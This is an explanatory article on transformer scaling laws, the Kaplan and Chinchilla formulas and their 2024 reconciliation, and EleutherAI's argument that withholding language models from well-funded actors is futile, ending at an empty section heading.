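# Transformer scaling laws and whether well-funded actors can replicate frontier language models

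## What is the argument that withholding a language model is futile?

Transformer scaling laws are fitted formulas that use a language model's size, the amount of training text, and the amount of training computation to estimate how accurately the model will predict text. Developers use these laws to plan expensive training runs, but the laws also matter to the decision to withhold a model. If a model's abilities grow in a regular way with its scale, and anyone with enough money can buy scale, then keeping a model private may only delay a rich competitor in building an equal one. EleutherAI, a collective of volunteer researchers, made this argument in 2021 to defend its plan to build a model like OpenAI's GPT-3 and give it away.

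### Basic terms

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens in a text, given the text so far. Tokens are whole words or fragments of words. Most large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. For each token it processes, a transformer computes how much weight to give the information from each earlier token.

The network's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers that start out random. In training, a program feeds text to the model, compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts each parameter slightly to make that token more probable. The trained values are the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further for a new purpose. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may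 download.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next. The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the probability was one in a hundred. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts loss from the model's size, training data or training compute.

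Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, about two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. The researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Simon Willison's *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (2024), says the GPT-3 models were trained on 300 billion tokens. For the largest, with 175 billion parameters, the rule gives roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. This long first stage of training on text is called pretraining. Developers now follow it with post-training, which includes reinforcement learning and shapes what the model can do for its users. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time.

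A developer can withhold a model's weights, public access to the model, the method behind it (training code, data, technical details), or even the news that it exists. Many developers choose a compromise between full release and withholding everything. OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights but let customers send text to the model through an API, an interface over the internet. Another compromise is staged release, which *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes as releasing a system in steps over a set period, so that the developer can watch for misuse and study possible harms between steps.

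Outsiders can get past such barriers through theft or leaks. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* cites the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose weights leaked 12 days after Stability AI first offered access to a hosted version. The futility argument is instead about replication, in which someone trains their own model of equal capability. It mainly concerns well-funded actors, meaning firms or states that can pay for a frontier training run and the research that precedes it.

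### GPT-2, a model withheld for nine months

*Better language models and their implications*, which OpenAI published on 14 February 2019, started the dispute by announcing GPT-2. OpenAI had trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages linked in upvoted posts on the forum site Reddit. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects, though on familiar topics only about half its attempts were reasonable. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam and phishing, so it withheld the weights, dataset and training code, and released a technical paper and a much smaller model.

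OpenAI expected that withholding the model would initially limit the number of organisations that could publish an equivalent, and would give the field time to discuss the consequences. It did not claim that this would stop anyone competent. Over the next nine months, it released progressively larger versions and spoke more bluntly about replication.

| Date (2019) | Largest GPT-2 model released | OpenAI on replication |
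|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce its results. |
| May | 355 million | OpenAI believed that many actors could already train a system of this capability. |
| August | 774 million | OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | OpenAI accepted that motivated actors can replicate language models without a release. |

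OpenAI did not name the "more than five groups" or report how good their copies were. In the same August post, it said that nobody had yet publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size. One copy whose history is public was a failure. Connor Leahy, then a student at the Technical University of Munich and later a co-founder of EleutherAI, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on free computing time from Google. By his own estimate, he spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on it. According to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a LessWrong forum post that takes its title from Leahy's own essay, his copy was weaker than even the smallest model OpenAI had released. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) still counted the Munich effort among the replications in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on the staged release.

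Leahy had announced that he would publish his copy on 1 July 2019, and he asked readers to talk him out of it. Three OpenAI researchers spoke with him for an hour without convincing him, but a conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, persuaded him to withhold the model. Leahy still stood by most of his case for release, but he had come to think that someone would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that researchers needed to get into the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns before then.

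In August 2019, six months after OpenAI's announcement, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter model in *OpenGPT-2*. Two master's students with no experience of language modelling had done the work. They adapted the code and settings of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and rebuilt the withheld dataset from OpenAI's brief description of it. Their model predicted most test texts about as well as GPT-2 did. They valued the cloud computing at about $50,000, and Google supplied it free. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023) reported that the rebuilt dataset was being downloaded close to 500,000 times a month.

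MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought the replications had made OpenAI's secrecy moot, while Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, thought staged release had been a useful experiment. OpenAI partly agreed with the critics. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released the smaller versions, "security through obscurity" could no longer serve as a release strategy.

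But replication was only one of OpenAI's reasons for publishing the full model. OpenAI had also found no strong evidence of misuse, and it judged the full model only a small step beyond the version already public, since readers in a Cornell University survey gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the earlier version's. The episode therefore shows that a model withheld in 2019 was cheap to copy, but it provides little evidence about withholding a dangerous model, because GPT-2 was hardly dangerous. Jack Clark, one of the OpenAI staff behind the decision, later drew a similar lesson in an essay that Willison (2024) quotes in *GPT-2 five years later*. Clark wrote that the things he and others forecast will happen at some point, but that they have a poor record of predicting when, at what scale and how severely.

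### EleutherAI's case for release

OpenAI followed GPT-2 with GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size. *Language models are few-shot learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, reported that scale alone greatly improved a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples. OpenAI published the paper in May but did not release the weights. That July, Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI as a Discord chat server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. Within a year, the volunteers had released GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion.

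The collective defended these releases in a blog post, *Why Release a Large Language Model?* The post appeared no later than July 2021, when InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J* attributed it to Leahy and presented it as his answer to worries about misuse, but the post uses "we" throughout and refers to Leahy in the third person.

EleutherAI's argument for releasing a large model began with the needs of safety research. Some important work, such as studying what happens inside a model, requires the weights, and some abilities appear only in large models. Researchers who can't afford to train a large model therefore need someone to give them one. EleutherAI thought it was safe to release a model at GPT-3's scale because GPT-3 already existed and no catastrophe had followed.

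The argument is that, if the scaling laws hold, there is very little anyone can do to keep well-funded actors from the same capability, since they can scale the technology up by spending more. EleutherAI claimed that more than 99% of the damage of GPT-3's release was done the moment the paper appeared, because the paper showed how simple such a model is to build: "The only secret was that it was possible." EleutherAI added that if volunteers with donated computing could build such a model, "just about anyone can", and listed organisations already at work, including Microsoft, Google and Huawei, by the names of their models.

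In the same passage, EleutherAI also expected the harm from such technologies to be heavy-tailed, with the most dangerous 1% of actors causing more than 99% of it. It offered no measurement for this figure or the earlier 99%, and both are best read as statements of conviction.

EleutherAI also argued that language models are only the latest tool for attacks on public knowledge. Troll farms and recommender algorithms already do such damage cheaply, and EleutherAI's remedy is to study the attacks and build defences. On this view, a company that puts its model behind a commercial API and calls this safety is engaging in security theatre.

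The passage also attributes to OpenAI an estimate of "at best a ~6 month lead time over replications". EleutherAI gave no reference for it, and no OpenAI publication containing it has come to light. The closest match comes from a workshop that researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities held in October 2020. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021), a summary of the workshop, reports that participants suggested developers might have only a six- to nine-month advantage before others could reproduce their results.

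That is probably the origin, but it is unconfirmed. The workshop ran under the Chatham House Rule, which bars naming speakers, so nobody can tell whether the estimate came from OpenAI's staff. If this was the source, EleutherAI presented the low end of a range as an upper limit and attributed a remark by unnamed participants to OpenAI. The figure was a fairly good forecast of when another lab would produce a better model, but a bad forecast of when one would replicate GPT-3. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* counts seven months from the GPT-3 paper until DeepMind had produced a better model, and 23 until Meta completed an explicit replication.

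### The argument in numbered premises

Set out in order, the argument has four premises.

1. The scaling laws hold. A larger model, trained on more text with more compute, goes on reaching a lower loss by a predictable amount.
2. Lower loss brings capability. A model that predicts text better can also do more of what users, including malicious ones, want from it.
3. The method is known. Published papers tell a competent team what to build.
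4. Money buys the rest. Whatever a follower still lacks, such as chips, data and engineers, is for sale.

EleutherAI drew two conclusions:

- Well-funded actors will acquire the capability, whatever the leading developer does with its own model.
- Withholding the model is therefore futile.

EleutherAI openly stated its premise about scaling laws as an assumption that all the evidence of the time supported. It did not state the link from loss to capability, but moved directly from scaling laws to "such capabilities." The omission was natural in 2021; one participant at the October workshop said that the growth of abilities with scale felt like a law of physics. But a scaling law predicts only the loss, and whether useful or dangerous abilities follow is a separate empirical question.

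The claim that the method is known was true of GPT-3's architecture but much less true of its data. OpenAI did not release the training text or describe it in detail, and EleutherAI needed many contributors and months of work to assemble a substitute, an 800-gigabyte collection called the Pile.

The premise that money buys the rest was the least tested of the four. EleutherAI's best evidence was its own success, but when Leahy wrote, its largest model, GPT-J, had 6 billion parameters, about a twenty-ninth of GPT-3's 175 billion. GPT-J matched OpenAI's published results for a GPT-3 version of similar size, which supports the premise at small scale but doesn't show whether "just about anyone" could have built the 175-billion-parameter model. EleutherAI's list of other developers is also weaker evidence than it looks, since it includes Nvidia's Megatron-LM, an 8.3-billion-parameter model that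 predates GPT-3. Larger models also aren't always better. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), a history of the collective, mentions a public 11-billion-parameter version of Megatron-LM that performed far worse than much smaller models.

Even if every premise is true, the second conclusion follows from the first only if the actors who can pay are also the ones who would do the harm, and if delay has no value. EleutherAI's heavy-tail claim is about harm, but the most dangerous actors need not be the richest. OpenAI's analysis of GPT-2 divided malicious users into three tiers by skill and resources, from the curious to state-sponsored groups, and Solaiman and colleagues concluded that staged release would mainly affect the low and middle tiers. The two organisations thus agreed that withholding a model does not stop a state, but disagreed about how much other actors matter.

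The two sides disagreed more sharply about delay. OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 to gain time, and participants in the October workshop thought a lead of six to nine months gave the few leading developers time to set norms for those who followed. EleutherAI cited a lead of about the same length as proof that there was little to protect. In 2021, neither side had the evidence needed to show what withholding achieves in practice.

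### The limits its authors set

EleutherAI's support for releasing models had limits. It would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, "say one quadrillion parameters", because no one could know what such a system might do. That is more than 5,000 times the size of GPT-3. A copy of GPT-3 adds little to the world's dangers because the original exists and others are building their own, whereas a model far beyond anyone else's has no substitutes, so its owner can keep it from everyone for a time. The futility argument is therefore weaker for a leader deciding whether to release an original model than for a follower deciding whether to release a copy.

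Phang and colleagues repeated the reservation in 2022 under the heading "Not Everything Should Be Public". They wrote that the collective carefully considered whether to release each major model, but could not apply the same scrutiny to research discussions it held in public.

Leahy went further at his next organisation, the AI safety company Conjecture. In 2022 it made non-disclosure its default and said that it would decide case by case whether to publish models, while EleutherAI would continue its open work. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) set rules for infohazards, meaning information that can do harm if it spreads, such as ideas that speed up the arrival of human-level AI.

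This is consistent with the claim that most of GPT-3's damage came with the paper, even though it looks like a reversal. Conjecture explained its policy by saying that the danger of large language models lay in the knowledge that they are possible and that scaling laws are true. If so, a developer gains little by withholding the weights after publishing the result, but could have gained a good deal by not publishing it. Leahy's 2021 argument is therefore a reason not to withhold a model whose recipe is already public, but also a reason to keep quiet about a discovery that nobody else has made yet.

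## What do the scaling laws say?

EleutherAI's argument rests on scaling laws, but its blog post did not set one out. Developers mostly work from two papers, one written by OpenAI researchers in 2020, shortly before GPT-3, and the other by researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2022. Both found that loss falls by a predictable amount as training grows. They disagreed about how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more text, and nobody fully explained why until 2024.

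### How researchers fit a law

To fit a scaling law, researchers first train many small models of different sizes on different amounts of text, then measure each model's loss on text kept out of training. They plot loss against scale on logarithmic axes, where each equal step along an axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor.

On a log-log plot, a power law, y = a/x^b, is a straight line with slope −b, because log y = log a − b log x. Suppose a model trained with 10¹⁸ operations has a loss of 4.00, one trained with 10¹⁹ has 3.57, and one trained with 10²⁰ has 3.18. Each tenfold increase multiplies the loss by about 0.89, so researchers can extend the line to predict a loss of 2.83 at 10²¹ operations before paying for that run.

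### The first laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues applied this method in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) to transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They trained the models on up to 23 billion tokens from an enlarged version of GPT-2's dataset. They then fitted a separate power law for each factor that can limit a model's performance, assuming each time that no other factor was limiting it.

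| What limits the model | How loss changes | Effect of a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | proportional to 1/N^0.076 | 16% lower loss |
| Training text (D) | proportional to 1/D^0.095 | 20% lower loss |
| Compute (C), divided in the best way | proportional to 1/C^0.050 | 11% lower loss |

Loss falls slowly as compute grows, because the exponent on compute is only −0.05. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, so a loss of 3.00 becomes 2.67. The model's typical probability for the correct next token then rises from about 5% to about 7%. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

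A leader needs ten times as much compute for each small reduction in loss, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute ends up with a loss only 12% higher. That 12% may not be a small difference in what the model can do.

Kaplan and colleagues also found that a model's shape has little effect on its loss. When they varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 while keeping the number of parameters fixed, the loss changed by only a few percent. Someone copying a model from a vague description can therefore get the number of layers wrong and still come close, as long as they know roughly how large the model is.

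They advised spending most of the compute on model size. The best number of parameters grew in proportion to C^0.73, where C is compute, and the amount of text in proportion to C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about five times as large on about twice as much text. According to Porian and colleagues, this advice influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

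Kaplan and colleagues did not expect their laws to hold at every scale. Loss cannot fall to zero because text is partly unpredictable, but a pure power law implies that it eventually would. Their laws also contradict each other at large scale. If the amount of training text grows as slowly with compute as they recommended, the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the text law allows for that much text. They estimated that this would happen at roughly 9 × 10²³ operations, less than three times GPT-3's training compute, but said the estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. They had no solid theory of why any of the laws held, and they warned that without one it was hard to say when to trust the laws.

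### A formula with a floor

DeepMind's researchers ran a larger study, with over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, summarised the results in one formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants that the researchers fit to the data.

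- E is the loss of a perfect predictor. Even a reader who knew everything about English could not always guess the next word, and no amount of compute removes this part.
- A/N^α is the penalty for a finite model. It shrinks as the model grows.
- B/D^β is the penalty for finite training. It shrinks as the model sees more text.

The two penalties together are the reducible loss, the part a developer can lower by spending more money. Both need attention because, in the formula, enlarging the model without adding training text shrinks the first penalty toward zero but leaves the second unchanged.

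From this formula anyone can work out how to spend a given amount of compute. Training takes about C = 6ND operations, so with C fixed, choosing N also settles D, which must equal C/(6N). Substituting this into the formula leaves the loss as a function of N alone:

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

The lowest loss is where the slope of this function is zero. Differentiating with respect to N, setting the result to zero and multiplying by N gives

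α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

If compute is fixed, making the model 1% larger means training it on about 1% less text. The size penalty then falls by about α percent, and the text penalty rises by about β percent. The change is worth making as long as the size penalty falls by more than the text penalty rises, and the best split is where the two changes cancel. Because α and β are similar, the two penalties are nearly equal in a well-planned run.

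Solving for N and D gives the best model size and amount of text for any budget:

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, and model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. A developer with 100 times the compute should then train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text. Under Kaplan and colleagues' rule, the same developer would make the model about 29 times as large and use only 3.5 times as much text.

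Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the split in two ways without this formula. In the first, they trained each model size for four different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. In the second, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and estimated which size would give the lowest loss for each budget. The two methods gave exponents for model size of 0.50 and 0.49. The formula gave 0.46, a small discrepancy that later turned out to be the result of a mistake.

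### The test of Chinchilla against Gopher

The formula implied that the large models of the time were far too big for the amount of text they were trained on. GPT-3 and competing models had between 137 billion and 530 billion parameters, but most were trained on about 300 billion tokens. A model of GPT-3's size should have been trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, according to Hoffmann and colleagues' first method.

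DeepMind could test this directly because it had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that the best model for Gopher's compute would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They trained one with 70 billion on 1.4 trillion tokens and called it Chinchilla. It predicted text better than Gopher in every part of EleutherAI's Pile that they tested, and did better on most benchmarks. It also took less compute to run because it was a quarter of the size.

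Chinchilla also differed from Gopher in other ways that could have affected the comparison. It had a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), a slightly different tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) and a different mix of text. Hoffmann and colleagues showed on a smaller model that the new training set-up alone lowered the loss. Chinchilla was also trained on more text than Gopher, so its training data was more likely to include some of the test passages.

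A smaller experiment tests more convincingly whose split between parameters and training data was better. Hoffmann and colleagues trained two models with 10²¹ operations each. One had 4.74 billion parameters, close to what Kaplan's law recommended, and the other had 2.80 billion, close to their own recommendation. They kept the models' proportions the same, and the smaller model finished with the lower loss.

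### Why the two papers disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it gradually at the start of training and lower it towards the end. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for runs of every length, so the learning rate never came down in their shorter runs. Hoffmann and colleagues thought this had made short runs look less effective than they were.

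In 2024, two groups independently tested the explanation, and both found that it was mostly wrong. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, recreated Kaplan's experiment and corrected its faults one at a time, using over 900 training runs on two collections of web text. The table gives the exponent for the best model size after each correction. It starts above Kaplan's published 0.73 because Kaplan's raw result was 0.88, and the published figure included an adjustment for batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates to its weights.

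| Set-up | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method, recreated | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the network's last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Lower the learning rate to suit each run's length | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and learning rate for each model size (constant learning rate) | 0.52 | 0.50 |

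The first correction concerns how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters and compute. They left out the embedding, a table with a row of numbers for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the last layer, which turns the network's output into probabilities for those tokens. The omission hardly matters in a large model, but the last layer accounted for about 90% of the compute in the smallest models that Porian and colleagues trained.

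The warm-up was a fault in the training itself. It lasted about 1.6 billion tokens regardless of model size, and the smallest models should have finished training by then, so they needed extra text to get through it. This made the best amount of text for small budgets look too large and not much less than the amount for larger budgets. As a result, the best model size appeared to grow faster with budget than it really does.

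Matching the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run lowered the exponent by only 0.03, although Hoffmann and colleagues had thought this change decisive. Porian and colleagues then reached an exponent of 0.50 without ever lowering the learning rate during a run. Lowering it still produces a better model, especially in larger runs, but has little effect on the best split between model size and training data.

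The other group, Pearce and Song (2024), worked mostly with algebra. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, they assumed Hoffmann's formula was true and worked out what Kaplan would have measured, given his small models and the way he counted parameters. Their simulation gave an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. They then trained five tiny models and analysed the same runs twice, getting 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embedding.

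Pearce and Song concluded that the counting method was the main cause. Porian and colleagues also rank it first, but they found that correcting it closes less than half of the gap. Porian and colleagues give the fuller account because they used about a thousand times as much compute and started from Kaplan's raw result, while Pearce and Song tried to explain only the adjusted figure. Both groups agree that model size and the amount of training text should increase together.

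Pearce and Song also explained why estimates differ on how fast loss falls with compute. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05 (0.057 before their batch-size adjustment) applies to the whole loss, while the exponent of about 0.18 implied by Hoffmann's formula applies only to the reducible part. A tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the reducible loss, but that third may be only a few percent of the total loss.

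### The refit

Hoffmann and colleagues had not published the numbers behind their formula, but they had published a chart that showed each model's loss as a colour. Earlier in 2024, in *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues read the position and colour of each point from the image file and recovered 240 usable training runs. They fitted the same formula to these runs and got different constants.

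| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

Two mistakes explain the difference. Hoffmann and colleagues rounded β to 0.28 in print, and at 100 billion tokens that small error in the exponent makes the text penalty about 13% too large. Their fitting program also stopped before it reached the best fit, as they confirmed. The published error bars were suspiciously narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

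The original constants imply that the best ratio at Chinchilla's scale is about 70 tokens per parameter, though Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20. The refitted constants imply about 20, in line with their other two methods, so the corrected formula supports the original conclusion better than the published one did. The best ratio is still uncertain after the refit. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, Besiroglu and colleagues could only place it between 4 and 40 tokens per parameter.

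### What the formula implies for GPT-3

GPT-3 makes a good worked example, since it is the model EleutherAI wanted to match. The refitted formula predicts its loss from its 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/(1.75 × 10¹¹)^0.3478 + 2085.43/(3 × 10¹¹)^0.3658
= 1.8172 + 0.0593 + 0.1321 ≈ 2.009

The text penalty is more than twice the size penalty, so OpenAI would have done better to train a smaller model for longer.

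To find the cheapest run with the same loss, keep the reducible part at 0.191 and share it between the penalties in the way the derivation requires, with α times the first equal to β times the second. The size penalty is then 0.098 and the text penalty 0.093. Working backwards from these figures gives the model and the amount of text:

N = (482.01/0.098)^(1/0.3478) ≈ 41 billion parameters
D = (2085.43/0.093)^(1/0.3658) ≈ 0.78 trillion tokens

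Multiplying these by six gives 1.92 × 10²³ operations, or 61% of GPT-3's 3.15 × 10²³. The last column of the table applies the same method to a developer who uses GPT-3's whole compute budget optimally.

| | GPT-3 | Cheapest run with the same loss | Best run on GPT-3's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 41 billion | 53 billion |
| Tokens | 0.30 trillion | 0.78 trillion | 0.99 trillion |
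| Tokens per parameter | 1.7 | 19 | 19 |
| Operations | 3.15 × 10²³ | 1.92 × 10²³ | 3.15 × 10²³ |
| Predicted loss | 2.009 | 2.009 | 1.992 |

A follower who knew the 2022 scaling law could have matched GPT-3's loss with about 40% less training compute. The model would have been less than a quarter of GPT-3's size, so it would also have taken less compute to run. But training it would have required more than twice as much text, which was the hard part for EleutherAI.

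The example also shows that the split between model size and training data doesn't have to be exact. GPT-3 was more than four times the best size for its loss, but this raised the compute needed by only 64%. Kaplan and colleagues had similarly calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most about 20% more compute. A well-funded follower can therefore use an inaccurate scaling law and still afford the extra compute.

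The 61% figure is rough because GPT-3's loss is close to the floor of 1.82, where a small error in predicted loss becomes a large error in compute. If the formula's prediction for GPT-3 were off by 1%, the least compute needed to match GPT-3 could be anywhere from 1.1 × 10²³ to 3.6 × 10²³ operations, and the upper figure is more than GPT-3 used.

There is reason to expect errors of that size. In *Skaling*, a study from Meta, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that Hoffmann's formula is accurate for balanced runs but wrong by up to several percent when a model has very little or very much text for its size. GPT-3 was an unbalanced run, with fewer than two tokens per parameter. The formula errs because it adds two separate penalties, which implies that extra text helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. In their data, increasing model size and text together lowered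 the loss by more than the sum of the separate gains. They correct this by raising the sum of the two penalties to a power k, which they also fit to the data. When k is 1, the result is Hoffmann's formula.

### Why the constants do not carry over

The 2.009 is the predicted loss for a model of GPT-3's size trained with DeepMind's methods on DeepMind's text, so it is not the loss OpenAI would have measured for GPT-3. Another developer's constants would be different.

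Loss is an average per token, and developers split text into tokens differently. With longer tokens, a model has to predict more text at each step, so its loss per token is higher even if the model is just as good. For this reason, Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the constants setting the scale of their laws have no fundamental meaning.

The floor on the loss also depends on the text, because some kinds are easier to predict. Chinchilla needed 0.34 bits per byte to encode the computer code in the Pile but 0.55 to encode the Pile's old books. A developer who trains and tests on more code will therefore find a lower floor.

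For a run with GPT-3's compute, split optimally between model size and training data, Kaplan's compute law predicts a loss of about 1.76, while the refitted formula predicts 1.99. Under the refitted formula, even a perfect predictor would have a loss of 1.82, so the two predictions can't both be true of the same text. Part of the gap arises because the two papers used different text and tokens, and part because Kaplan's law has no minimum loss above zero.

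The overall pattern carries over across datasets much better than the constants do. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their study on a public collection of web pages and on computer code, and found exponents for model size of 0.50 and 0.53. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books and Wikipedia, which were not in the training data. The loss on these texts was slightly higher than on web text but fell in parallel with it. The best split of compute between model size and training tokens may depend somewhat on the quality of the text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding by the Chinese developer DeepSeek that better text favours larger models trained on fewer tokens. Porian and colleagues did not see this effect on one of the datasets DeepSeek had used, and suspect that DeepSeek trained on the same text more than once.

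### What a law gives a follower

A developer trying to catch up can use a scaling law to plan a large training run from small ones. The developer fits the law's constants to small runs that use its own text and methods, then calculates the best model size, the amount of text to collect and the loss to expect. If the loss during the large run drifts above the prediction, something has probably gone wrong. Without a scaling law, the developer would have to guess the model size and training length, and would learn whether the guesses were good only after paying for the run.

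These small runs take little compute in comparison. Porian and colleagues used 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations to fit their final law on one dataset, and another 2.0 × 10²⁰ to find good settings for the small models. From these runs they predicted the best model size for Chinchilla's compute budget, about 1,600 times that of the two experiments combined. Their prediction was within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size. They also fitted power laws for the batch size and learning rate, which a follower would otherwise have to find by trial and error. Unlike a developer at the frontier, however, they knew the answer they were trying to reproduce.

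Predicting the loss itself is harder, but methods for doing so have also improved. Videau and colleagues save compute by training small models on varying amounts of text and larger models on only a little text. On their own data, they used experiments totalling 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations to predict the loss of three runs of about 10²² operations each, with an average error of 1.2%. Hoffmann's formula, fitted to the same experiments, was off by 15%.

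An error of 1.2% is still not negligible. At a loss of 2, it is about 0.024, nearly as large as the 0.026 difference that the refitted formula gives between Gopher and Chinchilla. The choice of formula also matters more the further a developer extrapolates. Videau and colleagues report that at frontier budgets, their formula and Hoffmann's give optimal ratios of text to parameters that differ by a factor of 100, though their runs stopped far short of that scale.

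The history of these laws also shows that a follower needs skill as well as small training runs. OpenAI's researchers were among the best in the field, yet they used a warm-up that was too long for their smallest models, which helped mislead developers for two years about how to train large ones. DeepMind never released Chinchilla, but it published the correction in a paper that gave the formula, the model's dimensions, the mix of training text, and a table of recommended model sizes for runs using up to 20,000 times Gopher's compute. Anyone able to pay for such a run could start from that information.

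## Do the laws still hold for today's largest models?

The OpenAI and DeepMind researchers both fitted their laws to small models, so applying either law to a frontier model of 2026 means extrapolating far beyond the data. People who say the laws still hold may be making any of three claims. The narrowest is that loss keeps falling along the curve that a developer has fitted to smaller runs of the same kind. A broader claim is that the curve keeps its shape when developers change their methods or run short of new text. The third, which investors care about most, is that more compute is still worth its price. The evidence is good for the narrowest claim, mixed for the broader one and mostly indirect for the claim about price.

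### Forecasts of finished runs

The best-known test is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss without using any results from the run. It fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models trained the same way, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It measured loss on its own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI reported that the prediction was highly accurate and showed the match in a chart, but gave no figure for the error.

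Outsiders cannot repeat this test because they would need GPT-4's training compute to place the model on a scaling curve. In the same report, OpenAI withheld that figure, along with the model's size, hardware, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Outsiders can check only the forecasts of developers who publish their work, and those developers' training runs are much smaller.

*About Delphi*, from the open research project Marin, describes a family of models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ operations. The largest has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. Marin registered a forecast of this model's loss in advance, based on runs with 300 times less compute, and the forecast was within 0.2% of the result.

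In 2026, Marin tried the same with a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Marin's model has 129 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion for any one token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the team registered a forecast loss of 2.252 when it launched the run, and that the finished model's loss was lower. A lower loss is a better result, but the difference is still a forecasting error.

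Both runs used 10²³ operations, about a third of what GPT-3 took in 2020. Marin's tests are much more open than OpenAI's, but at this scale they provide little evidence about the largest models.

An error of 0.2% in the loss also corresponds to a much larger difference in compute. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, the best run of 10²³ operations has a loss of about 2.03, of which only 0.21 is reducible. An error of 0.2% in the total is therefore about 2% of the reducible part, and lowering the loss by that amount would take roughly 11% more compute.

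The error also grows with the distance of the forecast. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that the effect of a mistake in the exponent is proportional to the logarithm of that distance. Suppose a developer estimates an exponent of 0.18 when the true value is 0.17. The predicted reducible loss is then about 5% too low at 300 times the largest fitted run, and about 9% too low at 10,000 times. These errors are modest for such long extrapolations, which helps explain why loss forecasts have done well.

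But this calculation assumes that the developer has found the right curve. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found published scaling laws hard to reproduce, and those based on small models unreliable. But in the paper's own experiments, models of a few million parameters did follow a scaling law with careful tuning, though extrapolating from it still required caution.

### New methods, new curves

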